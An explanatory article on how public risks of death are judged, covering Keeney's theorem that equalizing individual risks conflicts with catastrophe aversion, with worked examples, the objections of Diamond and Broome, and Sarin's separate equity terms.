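# Equal individual risk and catastrophe aversion: the conflict in judging public risks

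## What are equal individual risk and catastrophe aversion?

A public risk, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney defined it in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), is a chance that some members of a population will die from a project, a hazard or a technology. Governments regulate many such risks. *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, lists regulatory programmes covering food contaminants, firearms, aircraft design, nuclear power and pandemic control, among others. Researchers use "the planner" for whoever chooses between such policies on the public's behalf.

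Any planner wants few deaths. Two further aims concern how a given expected number of deaths is distributed across the population. Risk equity is a preference for making individuals' probabilities of death more equal. Catastrophe aversion is, roughly, a preference for avoiding many deaths at once. Keeney proved that the two aims conflict when deaths are independent and only their number counts, so their exact definitions matter.

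A planner may have good reason to want equal individual risk or to avoid catastrophes. As Keeney observed in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), a small group often bears the danger of a power plant while a different group gets the benefits, and the people near the plant may reasonably ask why the danger should be theirs. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) introduce catastrophe aversion in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* with the example of the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together because a single crash could kill both.

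### Individual risks and the death count

Take a population of N people. Each person has an individual probability of dying from the hazard in question, written p₁ for the first person, p₂ for the second and so on. Now let x₁ equal 1 if the first person dies and 0 if that person survives, and likewise for everybody else. The death count is the sum

d = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N.

Before the event, the number of deaths, d, is random, with some probability of each value from zero to N. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) uses this model, and *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to buildings that may collapse in an earthquake.

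The expected number of deaths is the average of d, with each possible count weighted by its probability. It always equals p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N, however the deaths are related, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This makes expected deaths easy to calculate, but it also means the figure doesn't show how likely people are to die together.

Two people's deaths are independent when one death doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both die is then the product of their individual risks, p₁ × p₂. Fatal falls at home in two distant towns are nearly independent. Deaths are positively correlated when one is more likely if the other occurs, as in a flood or the collapse of a crowded bridge. If everyone has the same risk and the correlation is perfect, either all die or none do. Deaths can also be negatively correlated. When the people in a lifeboat draw straws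 to decide who goes overboard, one person's death makes the others safe.

### Four ways to expect one death

Suppose that 100 people face a danger with one expected death. Here are four forms the danger could take.

- Option A: one named person dies for certain, and the other 99 are safe.
- Option B: a fair lottery picks one of the 100, and that person dies.
- Option C: each person faces an independent risk of 1/100.
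- Option D: with probability 1/100 all 100 die together, and otherwise nobody dies.

| Option | Individual risk | Death count | Expected deaths | Variance of the death count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for one person, 0 for the other 99 | always 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/100 for everyone | always 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1/100 for everyone | usually 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| D | 1/100 for everyone | 0 or 100 | 1 | 99 |

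The variance is the average squared distance of the death count from its expected value, which is 1 here. Under option C, the chance of no deaths is about 0.366, of exactly one about 0.370, and of two or more about 0.264. The chance of five or more is roughly 1 in 300. The chance that all 100 people die is 10⁻²⁰⁰ under option C, where deaths are independent, compared with 1/100 under option D.

In an early survey on the choice between B and C, described in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether the certain death of one as yet unidentified person in a population of N is equivalent to an independent 1/N risk of death for everyone.

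B, C and D give every person exactly the same risk but differ in how the deaths depend on one another, so a planner who insists on equal risk still has to choose among three very different dangers. The difference shows in the variance of the number of deaths. This variance is the sum of what each person contributes alone and what each pair of people contributes, which is positive if their deaths tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. In all three options each person alone contributes 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, or 0.99 for the hundred. The pairs contribute nothing under C and add 98.01 under D. Under B they subtract the whole 0.99, because one person's death guarantees that everyone else survives.

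### Rows and columns: ex ante and ex post

A grid makes the comparison easier to see. The philosopher Luc Bovens, in *Evaluating risky prospects* (2014), gives each person a row and each possible state of the world a column. For the present example, take 100 rows and 100 equally likely columns, and mark a cell wherever that person dies in that state. Option A fills one row with marks. Option B runs down the diagonal, with one mark in each row and each column. Option D fills one column. (Option C does not fit in a grid this size. It needs a column for every possible set of victims, 2¹⁰⁰ of them, with unequal probabilities.)

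The number of marks in a row gives a person's individual risk, and the number in a column gives the death count in that state. Expected deaths depend only on the total number of marks, which is 100 in each of A, B and D. A planner who considers only expected deaths is therefore indifferent between condemning a named person, holding a lottery and gambling with the whole group. This planner overlooks both risk equity, which concerns the rows, and catastrophe aversion, which concerns the columns.

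Bovens finds the same patterns in food safety. Raw milk might cause a rare outbreak with mass casualties, which resembles D. It might instead cause isolated deaths that could happen to anyone, or isolated deaths mainly among the elderly, which is a less extreme version of A.

A planner who judges a risk ex ante works along the rows, first evaluating each person's chances and then combining those evaluations. A planner who judges it ex post works down the columns, evaluating who lives and who dies in each state and then weighting the states by their probabilities. Bovens considers "ex post" a poor name, because the planner makes this judgement before the event too. The two methods give the same result if the planner only adds up well-being, but they can give different results if its distribution also matters.

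Risk equity is an ex ante aim and catastrophe aversion an ex post one. A planner who works down the columns may also have a separate concern for fairness among the people in a single column. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish the equity of the process that leads to deaths from the equity of the deaths themselves. Under B, one person dies and 99 live whatever happens, while under D everybody shares the same fate. Disliking unequal fates is therefore an ex post reason to prefer D, and disliking catastrophes is an ex post reason to prefer B.

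### Making risks more equal

Defining "more equal" requires a test that works for any list of risks, and the standard one comes from the study of income inequality. A risk transfer lowers one person's higher risk p₁ and raises another person's lower risk p₂ by the same amount, which can be at most half the gap between them. If the risks are 0.3 and 0.1, the planner can transfer up to 0.1, which would make both risks 0.2. The limit ensures that the person who started with the higher risk doesn't end up with the lower one. Economists call this a Pigou–Dalton transfer, a term that originally described moving money from a richer person to a poorer one.

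One list of risks is more equitable than another if a series of such transfers leads from the second to the first, with people free to swap positions along the way. Option A becomes a list of equal risks after 99 transfers of 1/100, one from the doomed person to each of the others. The same transfers could end in B, C or D, because they determine each person's risk but not how the deaths depend on one another.

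Some pairs of lists can't be ranked by equity. Among three people, risks of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 are neither more nor less equitable than risks of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The first list has the higher maximum risk and the second has the lower minimum, so no series of equalizing transfers can turn either list into the other.

The risk analyst Tony Cox has objected that one person cannot hand a risk of death to another, as they could income. This is true but barely weakens the definition, which, as Bernard and colleagues reply, requires only that different policies exist under which the two people face different risks. For example, a regulator who moves a flight path changes who is in danger without physically transferring anything.

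### Making the death count more catastrophic

In ordinary speech a catastrophe is a very large disaster, but the technical definition has no size threshold and applies to two deaths as readily as to two million. One risk is more catastrophic than another if its death count is a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning that the expected number of deaths is the same but probability has moved outwards from the middle. For example, an even chance of no deaths or two is more catastrophic than a certainty of one death. Option C is more catastrophic than B in this sense, and D is more catastrophic than C, since moving all the probability in C out to the two ends, 0 and 100, gives D.

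Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less catastrophic of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, and catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference. Rheinberger and Treich note that Keeney's definition was narrower and covered only gambles with two possible outcomes, one of which is that nobody dies.

Suppose the President and Vice President are both flying, and each flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. If they travel together, both die with probability 0.001. If they take separate planes, the chance of losing both drops to one in a million, but the chance of losing exactly one is now almost 0.002. Each leader's own risk is the same either way. Separate planes are the catastrophe-averse choice, but they make it about twice as likely that at least one of them dies.

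Expected utility theory expresses these attitudes mathematically. The planner assigns a utility u(d) to each possible number of deaths d, lower for more deaths, and ranks risks by the probability-weighted average of u(d). If each additional death lowers u by more than the one before, u is concave and the planner is catastrophe-averse. If each lowers it by less, u is convex and the planner is catastrophe-accepting. If each lowers it by the same amount, u is linear and the planner is neutral, ranking risks only by expected deaths.

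With the concave function u(d) = −d², options A and B score −1, option C scores −1.99 and option D scores −100. With the convex function u(d) = −√d, the order reverses. A and B still score −1, but C scores about −0.77 and D scores −0.1. A and B tie under any u, although only B spreads the risk equally.

Higher variance would be a simpler definition of "more catastrophic". It agrees with the definition used here on the four options, but not in general. In *Increasing Risk* (1970), the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz examined four natural ways of saying that one random quantity is riskier than another with the same mean: it equals the other plus random noise, it has more weight in the tails, everyone with a concave utility function prefers the other, or it has a higher variance. The first three are equivalent. The fourth is weaker, because a mean-preserving spread always raises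 the variance, but a rise in variance need not come from a mean-preserving spread.

Bernard and colleagues give an example with three people and 1.5 expected deaths. In the first situation, the chances of zero, one, two and three deaths are 1/16, 8/16, 5/16 and 2/16. In the second, two people die with probability 12/16 and otherwise nobody does. The variance is 0.625 in the first and 0.75 in the second, so a planner whose utility from d deaths is u(d) = −d² prefers the first. But all three people can die only in the first. Another planner gives each of the first two deaths a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 2. This planner's average utility is −1.625 in the first situation and −1.5 in the second, so this planner prefers the second. Both planners are catastrophe-averse but they disagree, so neither situation is more catastrophic than the other.

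Variance can rank any two risks with the same expected deaths, but the stricter definition leaves many such pairs unranked. The stricter definition's advantage is that when it ranks one risk as more catastrophic than another, no catastrophe-averse planner prefers the more catastrophic one, whatever the exact shape of u. A policy can therefore raise the variance of the death count without making the risk more catastrophic in the stricter sense, except when only two people are at risk, where the two definitions coincide.

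## What did Keeney prove?

Keeney proved, using only school algebra, that risk equity conflicts with catastrophe aversion. A planner who prefers equal risks when deaths are independent must also prefer a small chance that everybody dies together to independent risks with the same expected number of deaths.

The question had a practical background. Keeney then worked at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering firm in San Francisco, and the report version of one of his papers, *Utility functions and equity of public risk*, carries a US Department of Energy contract number. He published three related papers in 1980. *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* separates the direct, personal impact of deaths from their indirect impact on society and builds a preference model for each. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney looks for utility functions that fit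 basic attitudes to risk equity. The conflict with catastrophe aversion appears in *Equity and Public Risk*, which uses a single function of the number of deaths.

### The assumptions and the two theorems

Lathrop (1981) summarizes Keeney's model in *Evaluating Technological Risk*. Keeney gave the planner one utility function for the list of individual risks, another for the record of who died and a third for the death count. He required the valuations of the list and the record to be consistent. A planner who follows expected utility theory would naturally meet this requirement by valuing a list of risks at the average utility of the outcomes it may lead to.

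The planner's utility depends only on d, the number of deaths. It makes no difference who dies, or how unequal people's chances of dying were beforehand. In Lathrop's account this follows from the other conditions, and it could do so by symmetry. If the planner considers only the gap between two people's risks, and not which of them has the higher one, then condemning the first person is exactly as bad as condemning the second. Swapping one victim for another therefore leaves utility unchanged, and such swaps can turn any record into any other with the same number of deaths, so all records with the same number of deaths must have the same utility.

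The same list of individual risks can produce very different death counts, as in options B, C and D, so this planner can't value the list without specifying how the deaths are related. Keeney assumed that deaths are independent both before and after any change in the risks, which also simplifies the arithmetic. Bernard and colleagues later dropped this assumption.

Risk equity then means that the planner welcomes any risk transfer between two people that leaves everyone else's risk unchanged. Catastrophe avoidance is Keeney's version of catastrophe aversion, limited to gambles in which either nobody dies or a fixed number of people die. If two such gambles have the same expected deaths, the planner prefers the one with fewer possible deaths, even though those deaths are more likely. For example, the planner prefers a 1 in 10 chance of one death to a 1 in 20 chance of two.

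Keeney's first theorem is that any utility function over the number of deaths that satisfies risk equity must be convex, which decision analysts call "risk prone". His second is that such a function cannot satisfy catastrophe avoidance.

### Two people

Take two people with independent risks p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is the higher. Both die with probability p₁p₂. Now transfer an amount t from the more exposed person to the less exposed one. The chance that both die becomes

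(p₁ − t)(p₂ + t) = p₁p₂ + t(p₁ − p₂ − t).

The increase, Δ = t(p₁ − p₂ − t), is positive because t is at most half the gap between the two risks.

The rest follows from the fact that expected deaths stay the same. If the chance of two deaths rises by Δ, the chance of exactly one must fall by 2Δ to keep the average where it was. The chance of no deaths must then rise by Δ, so that the three probabilities still add up to 1. The planner's expected utility therefore changes by

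Δ × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)].

The expression in brackets is the loss from the first death, u(0) − u(1), minus the loss from the second, u(1) − u(2). The planner therefore gains from the transfer if u is convex, loses from it if u is concave, and is indifferent if u is linear.

Bernard and colleagues use risks of 1/2 and 1/4 in their examples. Transferring 1/8 from the higher risk to the lower makes both 3/8. If the deaths remain independent, the probabilities change as follows.

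| Deaths | Risks 1/2 and 1/4 | Risks 3/8 and 3/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24/64 | 25/64 |
| 1 | 32/64 | 30/64 |
| 2 | 8/64 | 9/64 |

Here Δ is 1/64. Expected utility improves from about −0.677 to −0.668 with the convex function u(d) = −√d, but worsens from −1 to about −1.03 with the concave function u(d) = −d².

Making the risks equal raises both the chance that nobody dies and the chance that both people die, so reasonable planners could disagree about it. If a planner's only aim is to avoid any deaths, u is 0 for no deaths and −1 otherwise. This utility is convex, and the transfer is an improvement. Another planner might want only that somebody survives, as a government might with its President and Vice President. The utility is then 0 unless both die, which is concave, and the transfer is a mistake. A strong wish to avoid even one death can therefore produce convexity, which can look perverse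 when it is described as a taste for catastrophes.

The variance helps to explain why equal risks make the death count less predictable. A person with risk p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, which is zero if death is certain or impossible and greatest at p = 1/2. If one person is certain to die and nobody else is at risk, the number of deaths is known in advance. Spreading that risk over several people makes the number uncertain. In the two-person case, the variance always rises by 2Δ, here from 28/64 to 30/64.

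### Larger populations

With more people, the effect of a transfer between two of them depends on how many of the others die. If k others die, the total will be k, k + 1 or k + 2, and the same calculation gives a change in expected utility of

Δ × [u(k) − 2u(k + 1) + u(k + 2)].

The deaths of the others are independent of what happens to these two people, so the overall change is Δ times the probability-weighted average of the bracket over all values of k. If u is convex, the bracket is never negative, so the transfer never lowers expected utility.

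The converse, that risk equity requires a convex u, needs a further step because an average can be positive even if some of its terms are negative. A planner might therefore favour transfers in most populations even though u is not convex everywhere. The proof rules this out with a population in which k of the other people are certain to die and the rest are certain to survive, so that the average has only one term, the bracket for that k. A planner who favours equal risks in every population must favour them in this one, so that bracket must be positive. Repeating this for every k from 0 to N − 2 shows that u is convex throughout.

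The proof doesn't have to rely on the planner's preferences about people who are certain to die from a hazard, so it doesn't matter if such people are rare. If k people have risks very close to 1 and the rest have risks very close to 0, almost all the weight falls on one bracket. If that bracket is clearly negative, the whole average is negative too.

In Bernard and colleagues' version of the result, which does not mention the planner's utility, any risk transfer between two of N people makes the death count more catastrophic, provided that all the deaths are independent before and after. For example, 99 such transfers turn option A, the certain death of one named person, into option C, independent risks of 1/100 for everyone. After the first transfer, the named person's risk is 0.99 and another person's is 0.01. The chance of exactly one death drops from 1 to 0.9802, while the chances of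 none and of two each rise from zero to 0.0099. Each later transfer spreads the death count further.

Linnerooth (1982) gives a more realistic case in *Murdering Statistical Lives*. An oil-fired power plant exposes its few workers to high risks and pollutes the air of a larger population nearby, whose individual risks are lower. The budget covers either scrubbers or on-site safety improvements, but not both. In Keeney's notation, Linnerooth reduces the problem to ten people, of whom either two face independent risks of 0.10 or four face independent risks of 0.05. Expected deaths are 0.2 in each case, so a planner who only minimises expected deaths has no reason to remove one danger rather than the other.

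A planner who wants risk equity removes the concentrated danger to the two workers and leaves the spread-out danger to the four residents. Compared with the reverse choice, this raises the chance of no deaths from 0.81 to about 0.8145 and lowers the chance of exactly one death from 0.18 to about 0.1715. It also raises the chance of two or more deaths from 0.01 to about 0.014, and three or four people could die, whereas the reverse choice endangers only two. These differences are small, but they always go in the same direction. A catastrophe-averse planner will instead protect the residents and leave the workers at risk.

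Blanchet and colleagues observe that, when deaths are independent, a more equitable list of risks always gives a riskier total number of deaths, but a riskier total can also come from a list that is not more equitable. For example, neither of the lists 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 is more equitable than the other, because no series of equalizing transfers turns one into the other. The chances of zero, one, two and three deaths are about 0.281, 0.469, 0.219 and 0.031 for the first list and 0.288, 0.456, 0.224 and 0.032 for the second, so the second total is riskier, and in that sense more catastrophic. This cannot happen with only two people, because any two lists with the same expected deaths can then be ranked by equity.

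Hoeffding (1956) and Karlin and Novikoff (1963) had published analogous results in mathematical statistics before Keeney, as Bernard and colleagues note. A statistician would treat each x as the success or failure of a trial and ask how the spread of the number of successes depends on whether all the trials have the same chance of success. Keeney's contribution was to connect this kind of mathematical inequality with two things people want from public policy.

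### The clash with catastrophe avoidance

Two people are enough for the second theorem as well. We can set u(0) to 0 without changing any ranking. Risk equity requires the bracket u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2) to be positive, so u(2) must be greater than 2u(1). Catastrophe avoidance requires a 1 in 10 chance of one death to be better than a 1 in 20 chance of two. Then u(1)/10 must be greater than u(2)/20, so u(2) must be less than 2u(1), and no function can meet both requirements.

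For larger numbers, a gamble in which d people die with probability m/d and nobody dies otherwise has m expected deaths and an expected utility of m × u(d)/d. Catastrophe avoidance therefore requires the average loss per death to grow with d, whereas a convex u makes it shrink.

Keeney's condition is weaker than the catastrophe aversion defined earlier, which requires u to be concave. Let u be 0, −1, −3 and −4.8 for zero, one, two and three deaths. The average loss per death rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.6, so the planner meets Keeney's condition. But the third death adds a smaller loss (1.8) than the second (2), so u is not concave. The planner still violates risk equity, because the bracket is 2 − 3 = −1 when a third person is safe. Keeney's weaker condition therefore gives a stronger theorem, one that also covers planners who avoid catastrophes only in the simplest gambles.

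The conflict is just as awkward for a planner who starts from catastrophe aversion. When deaths are independent and one is expected, the function u(d) = −d² gives a list of risks an expected utility of −2 plus the sum of the squared individual risks. That sum is 1 if one person bears all the risk and 0.01 if 100 people share it equally, so expected utility rises as the risks become more unequal. The size of the effect varies with the function, but every concave u ranks certain death for one named person at least as high as any other list of independent risks with one expected death, which few people who worry about catastrophes would want to endorse.

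### From independent deaths to deaths together

So far every comparison has been between independent risks. But the planner uses the same function u for every death count, however the deaths are related. The table gives the expected utility of each of the four options under five versions of u. The two on the left are convex, −d is linear, and the two on the right are concave.

| Option | −1 if anybody dies | −√d | −d | −d² | −1 if everybody dies |
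|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one named person dies | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B: one person dies, chosen by lottery | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C: independent risks of 1/100 | −0.63 | −0.77 | −1 | −1.99 | −10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| D: all die together, or nobody | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 | −100 | −0.01 |

For −d², each figure is the negative of the variance plus the square of the expected number of deaths, which is −(0.99 + 1) = −1.99 for C and −(99 + 1) = −100 for D. For −√d, D has a 1/100 chance of a loss of √100 = 10, so its average loss is 0.1.

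Risk equity requires the planner to prefer C to A, because a series of transfers turns A into C. The planner also ranks B equal to A, because exactly one person dies in both. The planner must therefore prefer C to B. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott pointed out this consequence of Keeney's result. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers B to C. It is odd to call a preference for C over B equity, since everyone's chances are the same in both options.

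The next step shows that any planner who strictly prefers C to A must also strictly prefer D to C. On a graph of u against the number of deaths, a convex u never rises above the straight line joining its values at 0 and 100. The average height of this line over the death counts in C depends only on expected deaths, so it equals 0.99 × u(0) + 0.01 × u(100). That is the expected utility of D, so C can't be better than D. The two can be equally good only if u follows the line all the way, but then the planner doesn't care about equal risks, so they wouldn't strictly prefer C to A. D is in fact the best of all possible risks to these 100 people with one expected death.

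Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, uses a two-person version of the four options, which makes the force of the argument clearer. Each option has one expected death: a named person dies, a coin toss decides which of the two dies, each person independently faces a 1/2 risk of death, or a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. The expected utility of each option is u(1) plus the chance that both die times [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]. That chance is 0 for the first two options, 1/4 for the third and 1/2 for the fourth. Moving from the named victim to independent risks therefore adds 1/4 of the bracketed term, and moving from independent risks to the fourth option adds the same amount, so the planner must want both changes equally.

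At the low probabilities common in public safety, the planner must value linking the deaths far more than equalizing the risks. Suppose one person has a risk of 2 in 10,000 and the other has none. Giving each a risk of 1 in 10,000, with independent deaths, raises the chance that both die from zero to 1 in 100 million. Linking the deaths perfectly raises it to 1 in 10,000. Since the same bracket multiplies both increases, the planner values the linking 9,999 times as much as the equality that was supposed to justify the convex function.

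Independent deaths, by contrast, rarely produce catastrophes in the ordinary sense. The variance of the number of deaths cannot exceed the expected number. If ten million people each face an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, about 10,000 will die, with a standard deviation of about 100, and the total will almost certainly lie between 9,500 and 10,500. Equal risks directly add only modest spread. Most of the problem comes from applying the convex u to floods, collapses and explosions, where deaths occur together.

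Lathrop describes a decision of that kind, the choice of a site for a liquefied natural gas terminal in California. A technical analysis judged a site at Oxnard very safe, but estimated that the worst credible accident, which was extremely improbable, could kill up to 70,000 people. Politicians responded to that figure by requiring the terminal to be built far from any city, which excluded Oxnard. An accident with 70,000 deaths is as bad as about 265 separate accidents with one death each under u(d) = −√d, and as bad as 4.9 billion of them under u(d) = −d². Both functions are only examples, but risk equity rules out the second and every other catastrophe-averse function. Lathrop remarks that Keeney's convex function seems to conflict with the aversion to catastrophe found in some public attitudes.

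Many analysts had proposed measuring the social cost of an accident with N deaths as N raised to some power α. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, a 1984 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, reports the common view that α should be greater than 1, because one large accident seems worse than many small ones with the same total. Keeney's first theorem requires α to be less than 1. (Slovic and colleagues reject every formula of this type, whatever the power.)

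Equal risks do not by themselves lead to deaths in groups. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, describe four passengers on a sinking boat whose lifeboat is built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that exactly two passengers die, or let all four climb in, with an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and kills everyone. Each passenger's risk is 1/2 either way. Someone who insists only on equal risks can choose the lottery to avoid the worst case, or the crowded lifeboat so that the passengers share one fate. The lottery scores higher with u(d) = −d² (−4 against −8), while the crowded lifeboat scores higher with u(d) = −√d (−1 against about −1.41).

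A planner who wants equal risks is forced to prefer the crowded lifeboat only if they express that wish through a function of the number of deaths. Such a function doesn't depend directly on individual risks. It can reward equality among independent risks only by rewarding the wider spread in the number of deaths that equality brings, and it must then reward the same spread wherever else it occurs. A planner could avoid this by letting the ranking depend on individual risks as well as the number of deaths. Sarin reports an objection John Broome made in 1982 that had already given a separate reason to do so, which is that Keeney's planner sees no difference between condemning a named person and drawing lots.

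## Can a count of deaths express fairness?

Anyone who wants equal risks will prefer option B, the lottery, to option A, the named victim. Keeney's planner ranks the two equally, so he can't express this preference.

The problem also arises when nobody draws lots. Gajdos and colleagues imagine a country of 100 people, half in one city and half in another. A hurricane will come with probability x, and it is equally likely to destroy either city and kill everyone there. The government can spend its whole emergency budget on one city, which removes the risk there and leaves residents of the other city with a risk of x/2. Or it can split the budget, which gives everyone a risk of x/4. Either way, 50 people die with probability x/2 and otherwise nobody does. A planner who considers only the death count has no reason to split the budget.

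### Diamond's objection and Broome's

The difficulty predates Keeney's work. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a planner who follows expected utility theory and respects each person's expected utility must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example that *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) presents using two people, Ann and Bob, and a prize worth 4 to whoever gets it. The planner can give the prize to Ann or toss a coin for it. The utilities add up to 4 in every case, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

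If the prize is survival, this is the choice between A and B in a population of two. Letting utility depend on who dies, as well as on how many die, doesn't repair Keeney's model. Suppose the planner thinks Ann's death as bad as Bob's and gives each a utility of −1. A coin toss to decide who dies then has an expected utility of ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−1) = −1, the same as either certain death. If the planner thinks one death worse than the other, the toss's expected utility is halfway between the two. A believer in equal risk prefers the toss to either certain death, but no assignment of utilities to the outcomes can produce that ranking.

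The obstacle is the independence axiom of expected utility theory. It implies that if the planner is indifferent between two outcomes, replacing one with the other inside a gamble doesn't change the gamble's value. Suppose a fair coin toss decides who dies, Ann on heads and Bob on tails. If the planner is indifferent between the two deaths, we can replace Bob's death with Ann's. Ann is now certain to die, but according to the axiom this is no worse than the fair toss. Sarin credits Diamond with showing that a concern for ex ante equity violates this substitution rule. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, found the same obstacle in the models economists use for people's concern about others. Most of these models cover only outcomes that are certain, and extending them to lotteries by expected utility gives preferences without ex ante fairness.

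In *Equity in Risk Bearing* (1982), the philosopher John Broome applies the objection to Keeney. He claims that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, the kind used in expected utility theory, are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that they lead to an invalid conclusion about risk proneness. His example for the first claim, as Sarin reports it, is the tie between a named victim and a victim chosen by coin toss.

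The second claim is more damaging to Keeney's argument. In his first theorem, he derives a convex u from a wish for equal risks, but this step holds only if u should represent that wish. If a planner cares about individual risks for their own sake, the wish is separate from u and does not restrict its shape. The planner can then want equal risks and still think that each additional death is worse than the last.

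### Separate terms for deaths and for fairness

In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) studied the smallest case, in which there are two people and four possible outcomes: neither dies, only the first dies, only the second dies, or both die. He formulated six axioms about how a given number of expected deaths should be distributed over these outcomes. He then worked out the largest sets of axioms that a planner can accept together, first for a planner who merely ranks the possibilities and then for one who follows expected utility theory. The second planner has less freedom because, as Diamond pointed out, expected utility can't place a coin toss over who dies above the certain death of either person, as a mere ranking can.

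Sarin took a more practical approach and scored each option separately for deaths, ex post equity and ex ante equity. In the simplest version, the planner adds the scores together:

value = K₁ × (deaths score) + K₂ × (ex post equity score) + K₃ × (ex ante equity score).

The weights K₁, K₂ and K₃ can't be negative. The deaths score in Sarin's illustration is the average of −(d/N)², which is concave and therefore catastrophe-averse.

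To measure ex post equity, Sarin counts the pairs of one survivor and one victim. Among four people, there are three such pairs if one person dies, four if two die and three if three die. The score is the average of (2d − N)²/N², which is 1 if everyone lives or everyone dies and 0 if exactly half the population dies. The ex ante score depends only on individual risks. It is the sum of the gaps between each person's risk and the average risk, with a minus sign in front.

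Sarin applied the formula to two people. For the four options with 100 people, the scores are as follows.

| Option | Deaths | Ex post equity | Ex ante equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one named person dies | −0.0001 | 0.9604 | −1.98 |
| B: one person dies, chosen by lottery | −0.0001 | 0.9604 | 0 |
| C: independent risks of 1/100 | −0.000199 | 0.960796 | 0 |
| D: all die together, or nobody | −0.01 | 1 | 0 |

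Options A and B differ only in the last column, so the planner prefers the lottery whenever K₃ is above zero. The deaths score can stay concave, which Keeney's model doesn't allow for a planner who wants equal risks.

The ex post score depends only on the death count, so it merges with the deaths score into a single function u(d). If K₂ is less than a quarter of K₁, this function is concave and the planner ranks B above C and C above D. If K₂ is more than a quarter of K₁, the function is convex and the order reverses. Sarin found the same threshold with two people. A dislike of unequal fates is thus a second possible reason for a convex u, alongside the one Keeney gave, but a planner who adds only this term still scores A and B equally.

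A heavy weight on ex post equity can also make the planner prefer that all 100 people die rather than 99, because a lone survivor makes the outcome less equal. This happens when K₂ is more than about half of K₁, so anyone who uses the formula has to keep K₂ below that level.

The planner can calculate the first two scores for each possible outcome and then take the average, but must calculate the ex ante score only once, from the individual risks that the whole option creates. Sarin uses the coin toss to explain why. Suppose that condemning Ann and condemning Bob each have a value of v. Averaging over the two sides of the coin gives the toss a value of v, which contradicts the higher value the planner gets by scoring the toss directly from Ann's and Bob's risks of ½ each.

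The usual way of measuring someone's utilities fails here too. To find out how equitable a planner considers risks of 0.6 and 0.4, an analyst would normally offer a gamble between the fairest list of risks, 0.5 and 0.5, and the least fair, 1 and 0, and ask what probability of the fairest list would make the gamble just as good as 0.6 and 0.4. But a gamble with an 80% chance of the fairest list gives the first person a total risk of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and the second a risk of 0.4, which is the same list the analyst asked about. The only consistent answer is therefore 0.8, however strongly the planner feels about inequality. Sarin instead asks planners to compare whole options, for instance by asking how many additional deaths they would accept to make an unequal list equal.

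Keeney moved away from counting deaths alone in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, where he and Winkler put deaths and both kinds of equity into one von Neumann–Morgenstern model. They assign ex ante equity to decision strategies, which works as long as the planner judges each strategy as a whole. Diamond's problem returns if the planner breaks a strategy into its possible results and averages their equity scores.

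Sarin's ex ante score is only one possible measure, and it can miss an improvement in fairness. Suppose four people face risks of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.3. Transferring 0.1 from the first person to the second makes both their risks 0.5. This improves risk equity as economists define it, but the score doesn't change. Both people stay above the average, so the gaps from the average still add up to 0.8. Squaring the gaps before adding them fixes this.

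These scores also leave out past risk. A district that has been beside a refinery for forty years may have a stronger claim to protection than one with the same risk today but a safer history. *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* (1989) proposes refinements that include such historical inequity. It describes ex ante equity as the more controversial of the two kinds of equity.

### The trade-off that remains

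A simpler formula, with squared gaps and no ex post term, shows how much of Keeney's conflict survives:

W = −(average of d²) − λ × [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_N − p̄)²].

Here p̄ is the average individual risk and λ is the weight the planner puts on equality. The first part is the catastrophe-averse function u(d) = −d², and the second penalizes unequal risks.

| Option | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
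| A: one named person dies | −1 | −1.495 | −2.98 |
| B: one person dies, chosen by lottery | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C: independent risks of 1/100 | −1.99 | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| D: all die together, or nobody | −100 | −100 | −100 |

With λ = 2, the order from best to worst is B, C, A, D. The planner prefers independent equal risks (C) to a named victim (A), as a believer in risk equity should. The planner also prefers the lottery (B) to independent risks, and independent risks to a common disaster (D), as someone averse to catastrophes should. The two aims therefore don't contradict each other. But no function of the death count alone can produce this ranking, because it would score A and B equally and so couldn't place C between them.

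Equalizing individual risks and avoiding catastrophes still conflict when deaths are independent. If expected deaths stay the same, the average of d² rises by exactly as much as the sum of the squared individual risks falls. For example, replacing risks of 1/2 and 1/4 with 3/8 each lowers that sum by 1/32, so the first part of W gets worse by 1/32 and the second part gets better by λ/32. Every such transfer of risk changes the two parts in the same ratio, so whether equalizing risks improves W depends only on whether λ is above or below 1.

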